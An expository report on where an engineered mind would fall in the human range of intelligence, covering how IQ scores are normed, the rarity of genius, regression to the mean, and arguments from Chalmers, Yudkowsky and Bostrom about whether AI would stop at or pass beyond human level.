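# Where an engineered mind would fall in the human range of intelligence

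## What the question asks and how human intelligence is scored

An engineered mind is one that people build, whether by copying a brain, training a learning system or designing it directly. This report is about where such a mind would fall in the human range of intelligence, from the least able people to the most able. Much of the writing on engineered minds is about a separate question, whether anyone could build one that thinks as broadly as a human.

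Suppose a team builds a machine that can do what people do, such as hold a conversation, learn a card game from its rules, follow a proof and plan a week's work. The team has seen it do each of these to some degree, but nobody has measured how well. Should they expect it to be as intelligent as an ordinary adult, or as a great physicist?

One answer is that an engineered mind would most likely be of about average intelligence. Most people are, genius is very rare, and makers who don't know how to produce exceptional ability have no reason to expect it. Another view is that the human range is narrow, so an improving technology would pass through it and keep improving. Other writers doubt that an engineered mind would have a single place in the human range, since it could be far better than any person at some tasks and worse than a child at others. The dispute is about general capability, meaning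 how well a mind does across a wide range of mental tasks. Skill at one task isn't enough to establish this, which is why people don't consider a pocket calculator intelligent even though it beats everyone at long division.

How the team made the mind affects what they know about it before they switch it on. If they copied a brain, they have a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A faithful copy should think about as well as the person it came from, leaving aside how fast the computer runs. If they trained a learner, they started with a system that could do almost nothing, and an automatic procedure adjusted it over a vast number of examples or attempts until its results were good. Today's leading AI systems are trained this way, and their makers discover much of what the systems can do by testing them. If they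 designed the mind directly, they wrote out its workings themselves, so the result depends on how well they understand thinking. A project can combine these methods.

Words like "average" and "genius" place a mind on a scale that psychologists made for people. The best-known such scale is IQ, and how it is constructed matters for the argument.

### From raw marks to an IQ

The intelligence quotient (IQ) was originally a quotient. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount how the psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age, the age at which the child performed, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. The method never suited adults, and psychologists have since dropped the idea of mental age. A modern IQ is instead a norm-referenced score, which gives a person's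 standing relative to other people.

Morrison, Simone and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment*, set out the usual procedure for an online battery of eight short tests. In one of the eight, the test-taker clicks on numbered circles from 1 to 24 in order, and the raw mark is simply the time taken. The researchers sorted the marks of 130,140 people by age, mostly into five-year bands, and ranked them within each band. Each raw mark thereby got a percentile, the share of the band that did worse. They then looked up where that percentile falls on the normal curve, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve in which most cases lie near the middle, and stretched the curve so that its mean was 100 and its standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, was 15. In symbols:

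IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the percentile written as a fraction, and Φ⁻¹ converts it to a number of SDs above or below the mean. Someone who beats 84% of the age band is one SD above the mean and scores 115, while someone who beats 97.7% scores 130. For the overall result, Morrison and colleagues added up the eight scaled scores, ranked the sums, and converted the ranks in the same way. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used IQ tests, uses the same method.

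Two choices in this scoring method are conventions. The first is the standard deviation of 15. Legg and Hutter mention European scales with an SD of 25, on which the person with 130 would score 150. The second is the norm group, the people whose results set the standard. Here they were users of the brain-training site Lumosity. Most were paying subscribers, and about 30% reported seventeen or more years of education. A score of 100 on the battery marks the middle of that group, which is not a random sample of humanity.

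Once the scores follow the normal curve, the share of people at each level is a matter of arithmetic.

| IQ | Share of people | Number in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between 85 and 115 | 68% | 683,000 |
| Above 130 | about 1 in 44 | 22,750 |
| Above 145 | about 1 in 741 | 1,350 |
| Above 160 | about 1 in 31,600 | 32 |

Scores become rarer at an increasing rate in the tail, the far end of the distribution. Seven times as many people score above 115 as above 130, about seventeen times as many score above 130 as above 145, and about forty-three times as many score above 145 as above 160.

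Test makers calculate the last rows of such a table, including the figure of 1 in 31,600, from the formula for the normal curve rather than by counting people. *The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of guidelines for reporting test norms, cites a rule of thumb that 400 people per reference population is a good sample when each population gets its own norms. A sample of that size would include about nine people with scores above 130 and, more often than not, nobody above 145.

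### How much of the bell curve comes from the scoring

Timmerman and colleagues distinguish two ways of turning raw marks into scores. A test maker can shift and stretch the marks to get the desired mean and SD, which keeps the shape of the distribution. Or the test maker can go through percentiles, as Morrison and colleagues did, which gives the scores a normal distribution even if the marks were lopsided or had two peaks. When a test maker uses percentiles, the normal curve in the manual is therefore no evidence about how ability itself varies.

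*Meaning by Norm?* (1999), a short note in the journal Rasch Measurement Transactions, criticizes a handbook on the Wechsler children's tests for the circular argument that ability follows the normal curve because the scores do, and that the scores do because ability does. The British psychologist Cyril Burt made a similar complaint in *Is Intelligence Normally Distributed?* (1963) about the followers of Edward Thorndike, an early leader in educational measurement. Thorndike held that intelligence would be exactly normally distributed if psychologists measured it in truly equal units. Burt wrote that Thorndike's followers took any departure from the curve as a sign that the units were unequal, which made the claim impossible to disprove.

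A better reason to expect a roughly bell-shaped curve is that the sum of many small, independent influences tends towards the normal curve. If you toss a hundred coins, the number of heads will usually be close to fifty. Seventy or more turn up only about once in 25,000 tries, because so many coins have to fall the same way. Intelligence seems to have causes of this sort, which *The origins of intellectual disability* (Plomin, 2022) says include many thousands of tiny inherited differences in DNA. The coin model also shows that the curve should fail where a single cause, such as a damaging mutation or an injury at birth, has a large effect on a person's intelligence.

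Checking whether intelligence follows a normal curve requires scores that haven't already been adjusted to fit one, from a sample that leaves few people out. Scotland has unusually good data. On 1 June 1932, its schools tested 87,498 children born in 1921, over 95% of the age group (Deary, Thorpe and colleagues, 2003, *Population sex differences in IQ at age 11*). *Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence*, which draws on two such surveys of Scottish eleven-year-olds, reports clear departures from normality. The mean was 100 but the most common score was about 105, and scores spread out more below the middle than above it. The pattern fits a mixture of two normal curves, one for ordinary variation and a second for conditions that cause intellectual disability.

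Some of the lopsidedness could come from the questions. The 1932 survey included a picture test on which the organisers expected most pupils to get full marks, and easy items bunch the able children together. But the heavy lower tail also appears in medical records. Plomin, commenting on a study of more than four million Swedes, reports that 0.9% had a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Nine-tenths of them were the low end of the normal curve. The remaining tenth, about 1 person in 1,100, had severe or profound disability, often from new mutations or chromosomal abnormalities. Another Swedish study, *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor*, puts the threshold for severe disability at 4.33 SDs below the mean, or about IQ 35. On a normal curve, only 1 person in 136,000 would score that low, less than a hundredth of the rate in the medical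 records.

The upper tail does not seem to have a similar surplus, at least around an IQ of 130. Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013), in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected in a Normal Distribution?*, examined ten large representative datasets and found that most had about as many gifted people as the normal curve predicts, or fewer. This is decent support for the curve's figure at 130 but much weaker support for its figure at 160, since a survey would need over 300,000 people to expect even ten of them there. Burt estimated that more than ten times as many children have IQs above 160 as the curve predicts, but his estimate deserves little weight. He extended a fitted curve from a sample of 4,523 children, among whom even ten times the normal figure would be only one or two. Psychologists have also distrusted his data since the 1970s, when critics accused him of inventing results.

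### The general factor

Adding up marks can produce a bell curve even if the ability being tested is not distributed that way. *The Myth of the Bell Curve* describes how Francis Galton, the Victorian pioneer of mental and physical measurement, analysed data on height, grip strength, eyesight and other traits. Each trait on its own fitted the normal curve imperfectly. When Galton averaged them, the fit was very good, as would be expected from averaging several largely unrelated measurements. An IQ is also a total over many different tasks, so the same concern applies, though less strongly, because the parts of an IQ test are far from unrelated.

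People who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do well at arithmetic, spatial puzzles and remembering strings of digits. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes this pattern of positive correlations as the core of intelligence research. The statistical factor that reflects it is called the general factor, or g. In an account Chen takes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, a score on any one test depends partly on something common to all the tests and partly on a special ability that matters only for that test. When scores from enough different tests are added up, the special abilities roughly cancel and leave an estimate of the common part, which is the justification for giving a person one number.

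The general factor describes how test scores vary together across people. It lets a psychologist infer much about a person from a short test. For example, people who can remember long strings of digits also tend to reason well. We can't assume the same correlation in a mind that is built differently. Legg and Hutter point out that memory and calculation tasks, which psychologists once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a machine. Chen thinks it is hard to determine whether the correlations would hold for intelligent beings that are not human. An emulation of a human brain would presumably inherit them, but we would have to test for them in a trained or designed mind.

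### Ranks and amounts

Every test has a ceiling, a level above which its questions are too easy to tell people apart. The Scottish survey of 1932 probably had a low one. Deary and colleagues analysed the scores of 79,376 children. A normal curve would put about a hundred of them above 145 and two or three above 160, yet the top band of scores ran only from 130 to 140. Perhaps the upper tail really was thinner than normal, but a test meant for a whole age group, including pupils who could not read, had little room to distinguish among very able children. Tests also have floors, which cause the same problem for low scorers. Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, found in their work on reading and vocabulary tests that some standard norming methods fitted worst near the highest and lowest possible scores. IQ is therefore least dependable in the range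 called "genius".

Even if every test had endless hard questions, an IQ would still only show how a person ranks against other people. *Meaning by Norm?* gives the example of a girl called Emma, who is at the 86th percentile for both intelligence and shoe size. The shoe percentile shows that she has big feet, but nobody could use it to buy her shoes that fit. Timmerman and colleagues write that norm-referenced scores give an order, and that a test maker who wants to treat the gaps between them as equal has to justify doing so. The ten points between 100 and 110 may be a larger or smaller difference in ability than the ten between 140 and 150.

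Thorndike's textbook *Mental and Social Measurements* allows ranks to be converted into amounts only if the investigator first establishes the shape of the trait's distribution. For intelligence, that shape is in doubt. Thurstone's *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* raised another problem, which affects units based on the spread of a group, such as IQ points. The spread changes from one age to another, so the unit does too.

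IQ also has no true zero. A score of 0 would mean a very low rank, 6.67 SDs below the mean, rather than an absence of ability. Ratios between scores therefore make no sense, and 200 is not twice 100. On Stern's old scale it was, in a way, because a child with an IQ of 200 performed like a child of twice the age. On the modern scale, 200 means a rank of about 1 in 77 billion, which is several times the number of people alive, so no norm group could support it.

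The scoring standard also changes over time. Average performance on IQ tests rose from one generation to the next during the twentieth century. Chen puts this rise, called the Flynn effect, at 5 to 25 points per generation. Test makers respond by collecting new norms, and Timmerman and colleagues mention review systems that consider norms outdated after 8 or 20 years. Where performance has risen, the same answers earn a lower IQ under the new norms.

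This does little harm when a psychologist compares one person with another, but it matters more for an engineered mind. A person at 1 in 31,600 is rare, but we can't tell from the score how much more ability that person has than someone in the middle, or how much further a builder would have to go to match it. As an example from the low end, Chen says that raising a machine's score from 50 to 55 might take a major advance but would hardly show on a scale based on how much people differ.

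Legg and Hutter concluded that IQ was the wrong kind of measure for machines. Some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and no ranking within a group expresses a gap of that size. The distribution of machine performance would also keep shifting as technology advanced, so that a machine could lose its standing without getting any worse. They wanted an absolute measure, one that would give a system the same value whoever else took the test. Their proposal, universal intelligence, is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

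Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent under test, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and simpler environments count for more. The measure has a true zero and isn't defined relative to any population. But no general procedure can calculate K, so nobody can work out the exact score of a real system. The formula also doesn't show where the human range would begin or end on its scale.

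## The case for an average mind

The case for an average mind can do without an absolute scale of ability. It depends on how common each level is among people, and ranks are enough for that. No author seems to have published the whole argument, so the version here is a reconstruction:

1. The engineered mind will be of the human kind, with a general capability somewhere in the human range.
2. Most people's ability is near the human average.
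3. Ability far from the average is rare, and it gets rarer with distance.
4. The builders know no method that produces exceptional ability.
5. So, before anyone tests the mind, the best single guess is that it is near the human average.

The claims about people are fairly well supported, at least up to an IQ of about 130, where survey data roughly match the normal curve. The claims about the mind and its builders are more open to criticism. Those two claims have to support an assumption missing from the list, that the new mind can be treated as a random pick from humanity. If that assumption is sound, the chance that the mind is a genius equals the share of people who are geniuses.

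Parenthood gives the claim about builders some support. Parents make human minds without knowing how a brain works, and most of their children turn out near the average. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), remarks that better sex would not give us genius babies. A team that reproduced human thinking but understood talent no better than parents do would be in much the same position.

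### What authors have argued in print

*Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong, comes closest to making this case. Its author counts the world's 7.7 billion people as general intelligences and doubts that adding a few million copies of "artificial Joe nobody" would help much, though a few dozen copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would. But the builders might have to try millions of systems before finding one that was extremely smart. On the normal curve, about one person in a million has an IQ above 171.

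The essay claims that extremes are rare and that builders can't aim for them, but it gives no reason to think that machines' abilities would vary as people's do. It compares the millions of attempts to the way engineers already work on machine-learning models, but this comparison is about trial and error rather than the distribution of human intelligence.

Others have expected machine intelligence to stop near the human level because of a ceiling. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recalls thinking that computer intelligence would rise towards human intelligence and level off just below it. By the time of the interview, the victories of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo had made him wonder whether computers would surpass humans. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes him as saying later that machines had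 begun to reach supposedly unreachable goals at an accelerating pace. Chalmers also considers the idea that our capacity to create intelligence might run out at exactly the human level, but does not find it very plausible.

The argument from rarity doesn't assume an upper limit on intelligence. Engineered minds could have an IQ of 160 or far higher, and the argument would still hold as long as their builders had no reason to expect such a mind. A machine that outplays every human chess player is a problem for Hofstadter's old view, but it doesn't show that a humanlike mind would be exceptional.

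### Copying a person picked by lot

The argument is most convincing for an imagined project in which a team draws a name at random from a register of all adults, the person agrees to take part, and the team makes a whole-brain emulation of them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires an emulation to reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. It contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style well but would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary left out.

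In this project the premises hold by design. The mind is of the human kind because it is a copy of a human. The human distribution applies because the lot drew from it, and the team can succeed without knowing anything about what makes some people cleverer than others. If IQ follows the normal curve, the chance that the copy is within d points of 100 is

P = 2Φ(d/15) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z standard deviations.

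| Where the copy falls | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Within 5 points of 100 | 26% |
| Within 10 points | 50% |
| Within 15 points | 68% |
| Within 30 points | 95% |

So if the team guesses 100, it has an even chance of being right to within ten points.

A real project would probably not produce an exactly average mind. Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, and anatomists do it after death, so the volunteers might be old, ill or unusually willing to take risks. A team that could choose freely might prefer to copy the most able person it could find. Random copying errors are more likely to harm a brain than improve it, so a flawed copy of an average person would probably be somewhat below average.

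Many IQ tests are timed, so a copy on fast hardware could score higher without reasoning any better. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, and on that view the team should slow the copy to human pace before testing it.

Nobody is close to doing any of this with a person. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They also say researchers don't know which biological details an emulation must include. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of about a 50% chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064.

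The latest large effort is at Stanford, where scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Such a model might also learn to predict a brain's activity without reproducing how the brain works, and Zanichelli and colleagues would then call it a simulation. The copied volunteer is therefore a thought experiment for now. It is useful because it shows what would have to be true of other projects for the same odds to apply.

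### The most likely value and the likely range

"The most likely value is average" and "it will probably be close to average" are different claims, and the second is much stronger.

The copied volunteer's most likely whole-number IQ is 100. The chance of exactly 100 is only about 2.7%, though that is about seven times the 0.36% chance of 130. The most likely value can therefore be a poor prediction. The average is a useful prediction here because the standard deviation is 15 points, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 85 and 115.

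Now suppose a team has trained a learning system from scratch. They have no more reason to expect it to be above the human average than below it, so they center their guess on 100. But they are much less sure than they would be about a copied person, so a standard deviation of 45 points, chosen here only for illustration, describes their uncertainty better. The most likely value is still 100, but the chance that the mind is within 15 points of it drops from 68% to 26%, and the chance that it is above 145 rises from 1 in 741 to about 1 in 6. The team can accept that average is the best single guess and still think the mind will probably be far from average.

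Not knowing how to make a genius might justify centering the guess on average intelligence, but it doesn't justify the narrow spread around that center. For a copy of a volunteer chosen by lot, the spread comes from the random choice. For any other project, the spread needs a separate defense.

"Best single guess" is also ambiguous when the probabilities are lopsided. The most common value has the highest chance of being exactly right, while the mean gives the smallest squared error on average. Among the Scottish eleven-year-olds these were about 105 and 100, so the choice hardly matters. But if a team thinks there is a 75% chance that its mind is at 100 and a 25% chance that it is at 160, the mean is 115, a level the team is sure the mind doesn't have.

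These odds are for a single mind, and they rise as more people are copied. About 1 person in 741 has an IQ above 145, so if a program copied n people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them was above 145 would be 1 − (1 − 1/741)ⁿ. This chance reaches one half at a little over 500 people, or about 22,000 for an IQ above 160. A large enough program would probably produce a genius even if nobody knew how to make one deliberately.

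### What a high test score would show

If the copied volunteer scores 145 on an IQ test, part of that score is probably luck, so the result is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems.

Test theory treats a score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average that the same test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test under identical conditions. The error covers lucky guesses, lapses of attention and the like. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. The statistician Truman Kelley used it to estimate the true score:

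estimate = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

With a reliability of 0.8, the estimate for the copy is 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 136. The standard error is 15 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 6 points, so the true score has a 95% chance of being between about 124 and 148. The chance that it is 145 or higher is about 1 in 15.

This regression to the mean occurs because more people have true scores below 145 than above it. A person can score 145 with a true score of 136 and nine points of good luck, or with a true score of 154 and nine points of bad luck. Good and bad luck are equally common, but people at 136 outnumber people at 154 by about ninety to one, so far more of the people who score 145 were lucky than unlucky.

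Schmukle (2025), in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, points out that the 136 is easy to misread. True scores vary less than observed scores because they contain no luck. At a reliability of 0.8, their standard deviation is √0.8 × 15, or about 13.4 points. The copy's estimated true score of 136 is therefore 2.68 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, which gives it the same estimated rank among people as an ordinary IQ of 140.

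Either way, the correction for regression to the mean is modest. In Schmukle's simulation of a million test-takers, with a test reliability of 0.8, the textbook 95% interval ignored regression but contained the true score 92% of the time for people two standard deviations from the mean. More testing shrinks the correction. If the copy averaged 145 over four versions of the test with independent errors, the estimate of its true score would rise to about 142.

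Regression to the mean is therefore a reason to distrust an extreme score, but it gives little reason to keep forecasting an average mind after a good test indicates otherwise. If the copy scores 145 on a single test, the chance that its true score is below 115 is about 1 in 4,000.

### When the correction applies

Kelley's formula requires the mean of the group that the mind came from. *Bias and precision in true-score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) notes that two people with the same score on the same test can get different estimates if the mean and reliability come from different norm samples. If the team had drawn its volunteer from a group of physicists with a mean of 130 and the same spread, a score of 145 would give an estimate of 142.

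The right mean is 100 for a copy of a person picked from the whole population, but nobody knows what the mean would be for minds similar to a trained or designed one. A team that puts 100 into the formula for such a mind has assumed that it was drawn from the human population, which is the point in dispute. The correction then can't count as independent evidence that the mind is closer to average than it looks.

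Even in the right population, the correction makes estimates more accurate for some people and less accurate for others. As van der Ark and colleagues explain, Kelley's estimate is the most accurate linear estimate on average, but the raw score is usually more accurate for people whose true scores are extreme. With the numbers used here, Kelley's estimate has the smaller expected squared error for true scores between about 80 and 120, a range that contains 87% of people. If a mind with a true score of 145 took many tests and the team applied the correction to each one separately, the estimates would average 136. Anyone who already suspects that engineered minds are exceptional will see this as a serious bias.

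The correction also accounts only for luck. If the mind had seen the questions before, its score would be too high for a reason unrelated to reliability, and the formula would not remove that error.

### The burden of proof

The starting odds are 740 to 1 against the copied volunteer being above 145. To make the odds even, the evidence has to be 740 times as likely if the mind is above 145 as it would be otherwise. For a threshold of 160, it has to be about 31,600 times as likely.

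Much of what might impress people about a new mind falls far short of showing that it is above average. It can hold a conversation, learn a card game and plan a week's work, but so can nearly everyone of average ability. The cost of the project and the brilliance of its engineers are no better as evidence, since neither affects the result if the mind's intelligence is treated as a random draw from the human population.

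A test score can be strong evidence. Before the test, the chance that the copy's true score was 145 or higher was about 1 in 2,500, which is lower than the 1 in 741 chance of an observed score that high because true scores vary less than observed ones. After a score of 145, it is about 1 in 15. One ordinary test has improved the odds by a factor of about 180, and a second could make it quite reasonable to predict a true score of 145 or higher. Knowing that the original person had done exceptional work would also raise the odds, as would a record of exceptional minds produced by the same method.

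The same burden applies to a prediction that the copy will be far below average, apart from the allowance for copying errors.

It is less clear how far this burden of proof extends beyond the copied volunteer. Only someone who accepts that human frequencies give the starting odds for a trained system needs evidence this strong before predicting a genius. Giving a trained system a 1 in 741 chance of being above 145 is a precise claim about what training produces, and it needs to be justified too. "We don't know how to make a genius" is not enough, because a team that knows so little about its method can't be 99.9% sure that the result will be 145 or below.

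### What the argument takes for granted

Outside the case of the copied volunteer, the argument depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false:

- Humanity is the right population to take the odds from, even for a mind that nobody copied from a person.
- The mind has a single level of ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes this as a common assumption in discussions of AI progress, and warns that an excellent result on an IQ test can't establish broad abilities beyond the test.
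- What is rare among people is also hard to build. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the smartest people may simply be better instances of the same design, much as one rocket car outruns another that has a broken fuel tank. Grace's target was the idea that AI would cross the human range in a blink, but the point is awkward for the argument from rarity too. If most people fall short of the design because of small faults such as harmful mutations, a team that built it without the faults might get an exceptional mind while knowing nothing special about genius.
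- Builders who know no route to exceptional ability won't reach it by accident. An automatic training procedure could find one that its makers never understood. They might also find one soon afterwards, if their method is what Chalmers calls extendible, meaning that they can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems.
- The mind in question is a typical product of the method. If the team made a thousand minds and showed the world only the best, the odds for a single random draw would not apply to it.

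## The case for a mind that passes beyond the human range

A team that trained or designed a mind of average intelligence would presumably try to make the next one better. The rarity of human genius doesn't show where those improvements would end. Two arguments build on this point. Chalmers's concerns the methods people could use to make minds, and the other, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concerns how small the human range is.

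### Methods that people can improve

Chalmers defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The case for passing beyond the human range depends on the step from AI to AI+, which Chalmers calls the extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, unless there are defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

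The argument for the premise is short:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

Chalmers thinks the last two steps follow from what "extendible" means, so the question is whether the method will be extendible.

Human reproduction isn't an extendible way to create intelligence, at least without genetic engineering, and brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. A team improves an emulation by making it more like the original brain, so the approach stops producing improvements once the copy is faithful.

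With three other methods, the team would still have the process that made the mind, and could change it and run it again. If programmers wrote the mind directly, they could probably improve it in several ways, as they can almost every program. If the mind came from machine learning, its makers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The same goes for artificial evolution, in which a team repeatedly varies a population of programs and keeps the best.

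Chalmers's argument doesn't require the first AI to come from one of these methods. If it were an emulation, researchers could run it on faster hardware, modify it, or study it to learn how thinking works, and any of these steps might lead them to a method they could extend.

The argument has a gap, though. AI begins at the level of the average human, and AI+ begins above the most intelligent human. An improved method might yield a mind only slightly above average, which is nowhere near AI+. To reach AI+, the improvements have to cover the whole upper half of the human range. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, and in a reply to commentators Chalmers answered that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough. He is right if the upper half of the human range is small compared with the total improvement. The definition of "extendible"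 doesn't guarantee this, so the extension premise depends partly on the claim that the human range is narrow.

Some researchers think that the "if there is AI" condition already holds. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems exist. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. If the commentary's standard is at least as demanding as his, the decades allowed for reaching AI+ have already begun. The current systems are built with machine learning, a method Chalmers expects to be extendible.

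### Whether people are at a limit

Chalmers defends the extension premise against the objection that people are already as intelligent as any system can be. He grants that physics and the principles of computation may set a limit somewhere, but sees little reason to think human thought is close to it. It would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit just recently.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that people are visibly far from the best possible design. Human brains evolved for tasks such as making bows and outwitting other people, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Yudkowsky also knows of no reason why building intelligence should suddenly become much harder just past the human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes that level as an accident of biology, set by limits such as how slowly neurons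 fire and how large a skull fits through the birth canal. Engineers don't have to work within either limit. Sotala points out that a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, while people can't drastically upgrade their brains.

The multiplication example is weaker than the rest. It shows that brains are bad at arithmetic, which was already clear from pocket calculators, but it doesn't show how much better than Einstein anything could be at physics. The general point is still strong, because people could be at the limit only if the most intelligence that evolution could fit into a primate's skull were also the most that anyone could build.

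A more modest objection is that people are at a local maximum, meaning that better minds are possible but every small change to a mind like ours makes it worse. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are probably many ways to improve them gradually. Designers can also spot a promising design some distance from the current one and go straight to it, which Chalmers calls hill-leaping.

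Chalmers worries more about diminishing returns. Suppose a system 10% more intelligent than its makers designs a successor that is only 5% more intelligent, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but they total only about 21%. Diminishing returns are mainly a problem for the later step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers also admits that if the argument for AI++ works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

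AI+ only has to rank above the most intelligent human, and stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the ranking. So doubts about measurement are less of a problem for the forecast of AI+, which is the one that matters for the human range, than for the forecast of superintelligence.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), on the website Read the Sequences, draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale is a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second scale has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near its left end, and it continues far to the right. Yudkowsky thinks the distance between the two humans is tiny compared with the distance from either to the chimpanzee, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart.

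In a talk that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quotes in *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, Bostrom turned the picture into a forecast that AI will not stop at the human level: "The train doesn't stop at humanville station." He said it may take many years of hard work to build an AI with the intelligence of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and still more to reach the village idiot, but that moments later AI would be beyond the physicist Ed Witten.

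The main support for the picture is that human brains are so similar. They all have the same parts, which Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, explains with an argument from evolutionary psychology. If an adaptation needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population, only (1/2)¹⁰ of the population, or 1 in 1,024, will have all ten. A gene that is useful only when nine others are present gives almost no advantage until those others are common, so evolution can't assemble complex machinery that only a few members of a species have. If general intelligence depends on such machinery, everyone has it, and people differ only in small adjustments to it. Yudkowsky compares differences in the general factor of intelligence to differences of a few millimeters in height among giants.

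The other argument is that it took little evolutionary change to get from apes to people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky notes that hominid brains grew only about fourfold in five million years, and that *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. Von Neumann's brain was less than twice the size of an average one.

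Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a more efficient brain would have evolved to be smaller and done the same work with less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so more thinking must have remained useful. This is decent evidence that evolution reached no limit on the way to *Homo sapiens*. It is weaker evidence about intelligence just above the human level, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in the very recent past.

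If the human range is narrow, a developing technology seems unlikely to stop inside it, but how unlikely depends on the size of the steps. If the range has width w and each system improves on the last by s, in the same units, then on average w/s successive systems will land in the range. If each step is ten times as wide as the range, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that any system lands there. If each step is a tenth as wide, about ten in a row will. For this argument to work, the range therefore has to be narrow compared with the steps engineers take, not just compared with the distance from a mouse to a human.

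### What the line measures

Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and, according to Yudkowsky's essay, said, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky blamed a cultural gap between people who grew up with science fiction about vast machine minds and people who didn't. But Hofstadter had a point, because the line in the drawing has no unit of measurement.

Several readers made this complaint when the essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias. One wrote that everybody can agree on the order of the points, but nobody can say whether Einstein was 20% smarter than the reader, three times smarter or ten times. Another objected to the argument from shared brain parts, saying that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that standard it belongs next to Einstein too.

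Anna Salamon distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. If a scale of intelligence measures design effort, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is far wider than the gap between any two humans, because the genetic differences between the species took much longer to evolve. If the scale measures accomplishment, it is less clear that the gap between species is wider, because the least intelligent humans have contributed about as much to physics as chimpanzees have.

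Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as the commenters thought. You can make the gap between Einstein and the village idiot as large as you like by choosing a scale such as the number of times each has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces accomplishments. A clone of Einstein locked in an asylum would publish nothing but would be just as intelligent.

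Design effort is the better scale for predicting where a project will stall, because effort is what the builders put in. But Yudkowsky's comparison uses evolution's effort, and what took evolution little time might take engineers a lot. Grace denies that the similarity between human brains shows that engineers could easily get from an ordinary mind to an exceptional one.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander once found the narrow-range picture convincing but later had doubts. His Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* tries out the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger as a difference (five units against two), so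 the same scores can be used to support opposite pictures.

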